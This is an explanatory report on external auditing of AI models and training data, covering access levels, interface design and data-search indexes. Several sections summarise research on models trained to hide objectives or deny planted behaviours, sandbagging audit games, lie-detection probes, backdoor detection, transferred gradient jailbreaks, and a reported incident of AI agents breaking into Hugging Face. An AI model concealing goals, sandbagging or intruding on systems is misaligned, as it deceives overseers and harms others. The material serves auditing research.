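# Standard interfaces for outside review of AI training data and models

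## What outside review covers and what an interface is

Outside review of AI is the examination of a model, and of how it was made, by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trains it. Reviewers may be auditors, hired testers, academics or government officials. They inspect artefacts, which are the datasets, code, logs and saved copies of the model that accumulate while the developer builds it.

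*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides outside review into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system and the organisation behind it. Both depend on what the developer will hand over, and developers almost always negotiate this in confidential contracts with each reviewer separately. An interface would replace some of that negotiation with an agreed way to request and receive an artefact.

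### Checking a single claim

A developer might say, "We did not train this model on X." In a July 2026 dispute, X was the output of a rival's models. Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to President Trump, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing American technology. The alleged method was distillation, in this case training Moonshot's Kimi K3 on answers from US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee responded by pointing out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15.

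That is a fair reply to one version of the charge, since nobody trains a leading model from scratch in two weeks. But it doesn't rule out distillation from older American models, or a short round of extra training on Fable's answers just before launch. According to their critics, the officials had not justified the accusation either. Outsiders could not check either side's claims.

The obvious way to check whether a text was in a model's training data is to test the model itself. Researchers do this with membership inference, a family of statistical tests that estimate the answer from the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where an owner wants to show that a developer did use their work. Such a test is convincing only if it rarely gives a positive result for a model that was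 not trained on the work. Measuring that error rate would require comparison models built the same way but without the disputed text. Outsiders cannot build them because they do not know what else was in the training set and cannot afford to retrain a large model.

Zhang and colleagues allow three ways around the problem. The owner can plant special "canary" data before the developer collects it, watermark the data, or get the model to reproduce the data. These methods can prove that a model trained on the data, but they are little use for showing that it didn't, because a model that fails to reproduce a text may still have trained on it.

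To check "not X", an outside reviewer needs the full contents of the training data, a way to search them, and reason to believe that they are complete and were used to train this model. A public summary is not enough. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An illustrator who wants to know about one drawing may get only a dataset's source and collection dates (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

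### What the making of a model leaves behind

Where to look for X depends on the stage at which X could have entered. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness, defines a stage as an identifiable step that makes a substantive change to the model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines how much developers disclose about training from one release to the next, adopts this definition. Developers divide the process differently and use different names for the stages, so the table below shows one common division.

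| Stage | Artefacts | A claim they could support |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw and filtered datasets, filtering code, source lists, licences | "X is not in our data" |
| Pre-training | Training code, settings, logs of the run, computing records | "This run read that dataset and nothing else" |
| Later training | Example answers, preference ratings, reward code, test results from before and after | "We trained the model to refuse these requests" |
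| Checkpoints, saved throughout | Copies of the model at known points in training | "The final model came out of this run" |
| Deployment | Final weights, standing instructions, filters, usage logs, incident records | "The public gets the model that we tested" |

Developers filter out unwanted material and remove duplicates, so the raw collection can differ a lot from the data the model is trained on. Some developers publish all their training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, offers all its training datasets for download, with reproducible versions and licences. "Open-weight" releases, in which the developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) but not the data, are far more common. *Instella* (2025), a report on a fully open model, notes that withholding the data makes it hard for outsiders to audit contamination, the leaking of test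 questions into training data, which inflates a model's scores.

In pre-training the model learns general patterns from its training data, usually by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text (a "token"). The developer saves checkpoints along the way, which may not contain the full training state. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of small language models, includes 386 saved training states and an inventory that also lists what was held back. Its developers saved a state every 20 billion tokens but released only every other one from before the 1.9 trillion token mark. Resuming from a released state restores the optimiser, the schedule and the place in the data exactly, but not the state of the random-number generator, so the resumed run draws different noise. A reviewer could use these files to check whether training leads to a similar model, but should not expect an identical one.

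Later training turns the pre-trained model into a product. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence: more training on selected data, an extension to longer documents, imitation of example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. The developers released a checkpoint from every major stage, along with the data mixtures and settings. In the Kimi K3 dispute, a suspicious reviewer would look hardest at later training, because a fortnight is long enough for a round of it and a clean pre-training dataset would not rule that out.

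Deployment adds standing instructions, filters and tools around the weights, and the resulting system can gradually come to differ from what anyone tested. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that swap in a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators.

Only fully open projects publish this much, and most of their models are small. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 evaluators of the leading closed models rarely if ever received training data, access to a model's internals or even basic documentation of its training.

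### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own, "outside-the-box" and "de facto white-box".

With **black-box access**, the reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. A reviewer might send a hiring model the same CV under a man's name and a woman's and compare the scores. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, likens this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

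**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. A reviewer could then see that a model which declined a dangerous request had been almost as likely to answer it.

**White-box access** lets the reviewer examine and compute with the model's weights, activations (the values passing through the network on a given input) and gradients (how the output would shift if the weights or activations changed slightly). The reviewer can also fine-tune the model (train it further). Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, gives the example of a reviewer who fine-tunes a model to find out whether doing so removes its trained-in guardrails. "De facto white-box" access is slightly more limited because the reviewer can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

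**Outside-the-box access** is access to the data, code, documentation and internal test results that show how the developer made and used the model. It includes searching the training data for X.

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so a reviewer could hold the entire dataset without being able to query the model. Cen and colleagues explain why neither data nor model access can replace the other. The same hiring data can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it, so data alone cannot establish how a model behaves. Access to the trained model can establish that, but not which of the developer's choices caused the behavior. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found by experiment that the value of each kind of access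 also varies with the task.

Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box if the reviewer only supplies the data, and as white-box if the reviewer also sets the training objective. Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues classify the reasoning a model writes before its answer as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. The Brundage paper is also inconsistent about training data, which its access table puts outside the box and its glossary puts under white-box access. So readers can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone what a reviewer could do. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about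 the model and the time allowed as separate from access to the model. This seems right, because a reviewer can do more with the weights in two months than in a week.

### The four parts of an interface

Suppose the reviewer checking for X asks the developer for a sample of the training data. The reviewer and the developer must agree on four things before that request is clear.

*Format* is how the material sent to the reviewer is structured. It might be a text file with one document per line, each with its source address, collection date and licence. Without an agreed format, the reviewer spends the first week writing conversion scripts.

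*Operations* are what the reviewer may do: draw documents at random, search for a phrase, count matches. The choice matters a great deal when the reviewer is checking that something is absent. If a random sample of 10,000 documents contains no trace of X, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that X appears in fewer than about 3 documents in 10,000. In a dataset of a billion documents, about 300,000 could still contain X. To check for anything rare, the reviewer needs to search the whole dataset. Charnock and colleagues sort the disclosure of training data into three levels, from lists of excluded topics and sources, to estimates of how much hazardous material the data contains, to a detailed account of its composition and filtering. Only the top level includes "controlled querying of datasets".

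*Permissions* specify who may perform those operations, on which machine, for how long, and what the reviewer may take away or publish. Granting access does not have to mean handing over files. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, points to application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another, as a way to give researchers access with less risk to trade secrets.

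*Meaning* is the part people are most likely to skip. It covers whether "the training data" includes the material for later training, whether the developer drew the sample before or after filtering, and whether "random" gives every document the same chance or favors those that the model read several times. If the developer drew the sample before filtering, the reviewer may find X and accuse a developer who in fact removed it. If the sample leaves out later training, the reviewer may sign off even though that material contains X. A developer can deliver a file promptly and in the right format and still answer a different question from the one the reviewer asked.

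### What an interface would let people swap

"Interchangeable" can apply to three different things, and they call for different agreements.

Swapping the *reviewer* means having a second firm take over or repeat the first firm's check on the same terms. This depends largely on permissions, and one-off contracts make it harder. Swapping the *test tool* means using the same evaluation harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and scores its answers, on a different developer's model without rewriting the harness. This depends mostly on format and operations. Swapping a *model part* means replacing one component, such as the filter that screens users' requests, without changing the rest. Meaning matters most here, because a score of 0.8 from one filter may not indicate the same danger as 0.8 from another.

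Progress on one does not carry over to the others. For example, two firms could run the same harness on a system whose parts nobody can separate. Casper and colleagues point out this limit in black-box access, where the reviewer cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

### Who reviews, and for whom

Companies also check themselves. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and staff their work requires, but extending that access to model weights carries risks. Outside reviewers have more independence but less access. How independent they are depends on who appoints them and who receives their findings.

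An *auditor* checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and gives a conclusion for others to rely on. Companies commonly choose and pay their own auditors, including in finance, but financial auditors' duties to investors and the public override their duties to the client. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have the same duties. They propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version.

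A *contracted evaluator* runs particular tests under an agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private organisations that do this work. The agreement sets what evaluators can see and publish, and the developer has more power over its terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both have publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. The companies sought this control in talks about embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company.

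The terms of an outside review can be restrictive even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents (models acting on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

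*Independent researchers* start reviews on their own initiative and publish their findings. They need no permission to test a public product, but they have only the access that the public has. NTIA lists legal risks they face, including claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

A *regulator* is appointed by law and answers to the government, the legislature or the courts. It is the only reviewer here that can compel a developer to open its files, and only as far as its statute allows. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government testing bodies, not regulators. They have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with deeper access than most reviewers get, but at the developers' discretion.

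## What each kind of model access lets a reviewer find

The argument that reviewers need more than a model's outputs goes back to Casper and colleagues in 2024. At the time, developers of the leading closed models let outside reviewers send prompts and read replies, and gave them a little documentation. Part of the industry thought access should be limited in this way. Casper and colleagues quote what they call an unsubstantiated claim by Google, made while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

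The main objection to black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a test can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. The reviewer's choice of inputs also biases the result, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because the reasons language models give for an answer tend not to match how they arrived at it.

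But Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not run an experiment comparing reviewers with different levels of access. They also conceded that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. In several direct comparisons since then, deeper access has not always produced better results.

### What each operation can answer

White-box access is a set of operations that a developer could grant one at a time. Suppose a reviewer is worried about a model behaviour, such as helping a user commit fraud.

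| The reviewer gets | What the reviewer can do with it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and score the replies | Does the model do X on the inputs tried? |
| Probabilities | Compare the words the model chose with those it nearly chose | How close did it come to doing X? |
| Activations | Read or alter the values inside the network | Is there something inside that the reply leaves out? |
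| Gradients | Calculate which change would push the model towards X | What would make it do X? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a few examples | Could it do X if somebody modified it? |
| Earlier checkpoints | Compare versions | Which stage of training taught it X? |

Black-box access can reveal more than the term suggests if the interface allows more than ordinary chat. For example, a reviewer can prefill the model's reply, writing the first few words and letting the model continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts both as black-box methods, since only text goes in and comes out. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access the ability to query earlier checkpoints, to query a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests,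 and to switch off the safety filters. A reviewer who can do all of this can test far more than a member of the public can, though both have black-box access.

A reviewer who can see a model's output probabilities needs fewer queries than one who sees only its replies, because each reply is a single draw from everything the model might have said, while the probabilities show the whole range at each step. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked out how many fewer queries the reviewer needs to estimate how far two served models differ. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If this distance is 0.05, the two models' pass rates on any pass-or-fail test of a single answer differ by at most 5 percentage points.

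Suppose each answer is *n* tokens long, the models sample each token from at most *K* candidates, and the reviewer will tolerate an error of ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a reviewer who sees probabilities needs about *n*/ε² queries, and no method can do better. A reviewer who sees only outputs needs at least *nK*/ε², and the best method that Price and colleagues found takes *n*²*K*/ε². The developers of the Qwen models recommend sampling from the top 20 candidates, so *K* can easily be 20 or more. A reviewer with probabilities needs fewer queries because they can multiply the probabilities to get the exact chance that each model would give a particular answer, and then compare the two.

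The same prompt sent twice can return slightly different probabilities, because a busy server processes requests in batches. Price and colleagues found that single queries could not show whether two software set-ups really differed or were the same underneath, but averaging over repeated queries could. Developers have a reason to withhold probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

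Activations can show information that the reply conceals. Cywiński and colleagues trained one model to answer as if its user were female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then applied the "logit lens", which translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they make most likely. In examples they say they picked for clarity, the lens showed strong signs of the user's gender while the model was writing its denial.

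Casper and colleagues describe how a reviewer could use activations to support a finding that a model doesn't pander to its users' politics. If no classifier the reviewer tries can predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed replies. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

With gradients, a reviewer can search for failures instead of guessing at them. The gradient shows which small change to the input would move the output furthest in a chosen direction. This works directly on images but less well on text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Reviewers without access to a closed model's gradients can sometimes run a gradient-based search on an open model and try the result on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective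 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. Gradients also let a reviewer search for changes to the model's activations that cause a failure. This can expose a fault whose trigger is hard to find, though a fault produced this way may not correspond to anything a user could type.

Fine-tuning a model lets a reviewer test whether an ability is missing or only suppressed. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that fine-tuning and changes to activations could bring back suppressed abilities that input-only tests had missed. The distinction matters most when the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, since outsiders can then modify the model.

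### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A reviewer who has the model from before and after a stage of training can ask what changed, which is a much narrower question than what the model might do. It may not take white-box access to answer it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions on the same ordinary web text and compare their logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a token *v* after the text **x**, they calculate

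Δᵛ(**x**) = ℓᵛ(**x**) in the fine-tuned model − ℓᵛ(**x**) in the base model

and record the tokens that fine-tuning raised most at each position. Then they count which tokens turn up most often across the whole collection. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may favour "cake" even in text about something else.

On models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without the researchers having to guess what to look for. The method also did better than an established one that compares activations, including when the fine-tuning data was diluted with ordinary text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model asked to describe how two versions behave differently performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break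 activations into features that people can interpret.

With the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a reviewer can subtract one set from the other and look for the directions in which the network changed most. Researchers have used this to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. It is hard to tell whether the weights are a better place to look than the activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the published scores can't be compared, because the main weight-based method was scored on its ability to flag individual inputs to backdoored models, and the main activation-based method on how well it describes what a whole model learned.

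A series of checkpoints can also show what kind of data a model was trained on. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports distinguishing harmful from harmless fine-tuning by how the weights changed between checkpoints, with an AUROC of 0.995 when 5% of the training was harmful.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two groups, here harmful and harmless cases. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The checkpoint method needs a collection of reference checkpoints with known histories, so a reviewer would also have to get or make these.

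### Trading access against queries and computing power

Access is only one of the things that a reviewer might ask for. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much it is worth compared with two others, the number of queries and the computing power available for analysing the results. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose the property to audit, written ψ, such as the size of a model's bias.
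2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Design a probe, a model *h* that turns whatever the auditor can obtain, *S*, into an estimate *h*(*S*) of ψ. Train it on cases where the true answer is known.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try, so that *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ) is one combination.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination.
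6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination, *P*(*r*).
7. Draw level curves, which join combinations that score the same.

If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", the reviewer can trade depth of access for number of queries. If adding a resource never leads to a better curve, the reviewer has no reason to negotiate for it. A working auditor could not run this exercise, because it requires every level of access and the true answers, so it is meant for researchers, whose results auditors and regulators could then use.

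Goyal and colleagues applied it to three tasks. In each, access starts with the model's final output, then adds raw scores or probabilities, and then adds the activations of the hidden layers (the network's intermediate stages), beginning with those nearest the output. They used the size of the probe as a proxy for computing power.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the real response, or the response to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
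| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

**Fairness.** The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap between the groups to produce a wide range of gaps. For reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs are enough to calculate it. A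 developer therefore does little to obstruct this kind of audit by keeping a hiring model's weights secret, but may obstruct it significantly by capping the number of queries.

In the manipulation scenario, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the model on a similar input that gets the opposite answer, and passes that off as the response. When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size, because the prediction alone doesn't show which input produced it. Averaged over the other resources, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, which is nearest the input, added 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.7. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer would find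 it harder to fake many layers of activations than a single answer. This is plausible, but their simulated developer did not try to fabricate activations.

The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a public dataset in which language models answer honestly or lie. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on cases where the model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

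Without access to hidden layers, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On average, then, 30 times the data did not make up for the lack of a single layer, although more transcripts could compensate for missing layers in Mistral. Layers beyond the first added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The models also differed in how much a probe could detect from their text, as full access added 0.21 for Mistral and only 0.08 for Gemma.

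Even with an AUROC of 0.98, a lie detector would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, it would raise about 55 false alarms for every lie it caught.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the others. In one setting, where the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Deeper access made performance in that setting slightly worse, and more training data often hurt too. The probes had probably learned in part to recognise an instruction to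 lie, which the unfamiliar cases often lacked. A reviewer who validates a lie detector on one kind of lie therefore can't assume it will work on another.

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and nobody knows whether their trade-offs hold for large models. The scores are also a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources, since a better probe might do more. The text-only probe got just a compressed count of the word fragments in each question and reply, without their order. A capable language model reading the full text might have spotted more of the lies, and the hidden layer would then have added less. However, the paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are.

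### The hidden-objective game

The best-known evidence that human reviewers benefit from deeper access comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

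This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it may seem, because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, and we can't tell which mattered. If the data contained the answer, a reviewer with the data and an ordinary query interface might have done just as well. Separating the two effects would take one team with the data but not the weights, and another with the reverse. Also, only one team was limited to queries, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

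### Whether more access is always better

*AuditBench* covers one of the missing comparisons, because none of its tools gave the auditor any training data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it, for a total of 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and in most conditions had one extra tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

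With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them through the target and gave the agent the results. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models that had gone through the tougher training in denial, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by an average of more than 3 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

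The most harmful tool altered activations to make the target more honest, and it cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to understand it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

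Extra access can't reduce what a reviewer is able to find, because the reviewer can always ignore it, but it can still do harm when time is short and the new evidence is noisy. The *AuditBench* comparison also somewhat favours black-box tools. Without the helper model, they scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. Their higher scores came from the extra work of generating and running inputs, and someone may yet find an equally good way to present activations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect presentation to matter less as agents improve. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than those that emerge on their own.

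Cywiński and colleagues got a similar ranking with their secret-keeping models. Prefilling was among the most effective techniques in every setting. Reading the activations consistently helped the auditor, a small language model, but less than prefilling did. The most effective techniques in both studies relied on operations that ordinary chat doesn't offer, so these results don't show that a public chat window is enough.

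*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tests what reviewers gain from being allowed to train the models they examine. A red team prepared five models, some of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately scoring below their true ability, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. After 160 person-hours it had identified one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

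In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models and had another 80 person-hours. Training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability of the sandbagger the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The team's final score was two out of five, which it could have matched by accusing every model. There was only one blue team, and the red team had designed the models to fool it, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the game shows that an operation such as fine-tuning can be excellent for finding out what a model can do at its best but poor for detecting whether it was hiding something.

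### Access, information and time

A reviewer also needs to know what to look for and have enough time to look. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities.

- **AL1** gives black-box access, including checkpoints and versions without refusal training, with basic facts about the training data and deployment. The reviewer has at least 20 business days. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
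- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data, probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, and a description of how the developer ran its own tests. They suggest it for a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients, a free choice of training objective, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports, for more than 20 business days. They suggest it for a step-change in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

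In January 2026, reviewers of closed models were still far short of AL3. Brundage and colleagues listed what outsiders were known to have received by then: API testing, some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, private assurances from the company on particular points, and one interview with a staff member. Reviewers also had little time; the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

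Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. That limits the value of deep access. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right code and settings for fine-tuning often takes weeks or months of trial and error, unless the developer shares its own. A reviewer who gets fine-tuning rights for five days and no documentation may therefore learn very little.

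The three levels are designed for testing before release, and their categories of information leave out records of how people used the model afterwards, which are often what an investigator needs most once something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that an investigator's access is the first thing that determines what kind of investigation is possible. It defines grey-box access as having the logs, the standing instructions and the record of an agent's actions, but not the weights. Most of that material would count as outside-the-box under Casper and colleagues' definition. The 2026 paper describes the typical outside regulator as arriving after the event with black-box access and depending on the company for anything more.

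Charnock and colleagues also say that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they expect a backdoor to be very hard to find with queries alone, even if the reviewer has the full dataset. But they suggest that deeper access could partly make up for a short review, since seeing probabilities reduces the number of samples needed. Goyal and colleagues conclude that reviewers can sometimes trade one resource for another.

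The experiments suggest that more queries can stand in for deeper access only when the outputs contain the answer. This is true of a fairness gap, but when a yes-or-no response had been manipulated, 1,400 queries were no more useful than one. Lie detection falls in between, and how far queries can replace deeper access varies from model to model. Goyal and colleagues did not vary time or documentation, so a reviewer offered two extra weeks instead of access to the activations has no measurements to go by.

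## How reviewers examine training data

Large training sets are too big for anyone to read. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 3.2 billion documents. Someone reading one document a minute, full-time, would need more than 26,000 years. Reviewers therefore rely on software to search, count or sample the data, depending on what they want to know.

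| Question | Operation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text in the data? | Exact search, then near-duplicate search | An exact search misses a reworded copy |
| What is the data made of? | Random samples, and counts by source, language or date | A small but important part barely shows up in the sample |
| Where did it come from, and under what licence? | Looking up each document's source record | The record is missing or wrong |
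| Does it contain test answers? | Searching for each test question and answer | The match is only a common phrase |
| Does it contain personal data? | Searching for known names, or for patterns such as phone numbers | The search exposes the data it finds |
| Could it teach harmful behaviour? | Automated screening, sampling, training a small model on it | Data that looks harmless does the damage |

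Licences are hard to check because a document's text usually doesn't include its licence. A search can lead the reviewer to the web page where the developer found the document, but the owner of that page may have copied it from someone else. The reviewer needs a record that the developer made at the time of collection, in one of the formats that a later section describes.

When training data includes personal information, a good search tool also makes it easy to find people's private details. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system. A developer can reduce the risk by returning counts instead of passages, though even a count can reveal that a particular person's name and a diagnosis occur in the same document.

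### Searching for a known text

Reading through several terabytes of text takes hours, and a reviewer may have thousands of passages to look for. An index saves time by doing most of the work in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built theirs from a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the sentence "the cat saw the dog", the order would be:

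1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

The entries that begin with "the" are now together, in places 4 and 5. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the total from their positions. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the sorted list, which takes only about 42 halvings even for 5 trillion tokens.

The researchers indexed five trillion tokens from four open collections of text: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. On RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. One machine with 128 processors built that index in about two days. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama, and can stay on disk while in use. It can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as a novel's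 title and the name of either of two characters. For a company that trains leading models, giving a reviewer a searchable index like this would cost almost nothing.

A count of zero means only that the exact string is absent. A stray line break or a different style of apostrophe can hide a copy. Searching for many short passages from a work instead of one long one can find such copies, but short passages also appear in unrelated texts by coincidence.

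*Infini-gram* measured how long coincidental matches tend to be. The researchers took text from outside their training collection and removed any training document that overlapped too heavily with it. At each point in the text, they looked for the longest run of tokens leading up to that point that also occurred in the collection. The median was six tokens. A six-token match with an illustrator's blog is therefore almost no evidence that the blog was in the training data, and coincidental matches would be longer in a larger dataset.

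Searches for leaked test questions have the same problem. If a sentence from an exam also appears in the training data, the developer may have trained on the exam, or the exam and the training data may both quote the same textbook. The reviewer and the developer have to agree on how much overlap counts as contamination before they run the search, because each will prefer a particular threshold once they have seen the results.

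Near-duplicate search finds copies that somebody has edited. A common method is to cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and compare two documents *A* and *B* by the share of runs they have in common:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity is the number of runs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one. For example, a 100-word passage in which no run repeats has 96 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions share 91 runs out of 101, so their similarity is 0.90. An exact search for the whole original passage would not find the changed version. A translation would share almost no runs with the original, so both searches would miss it.

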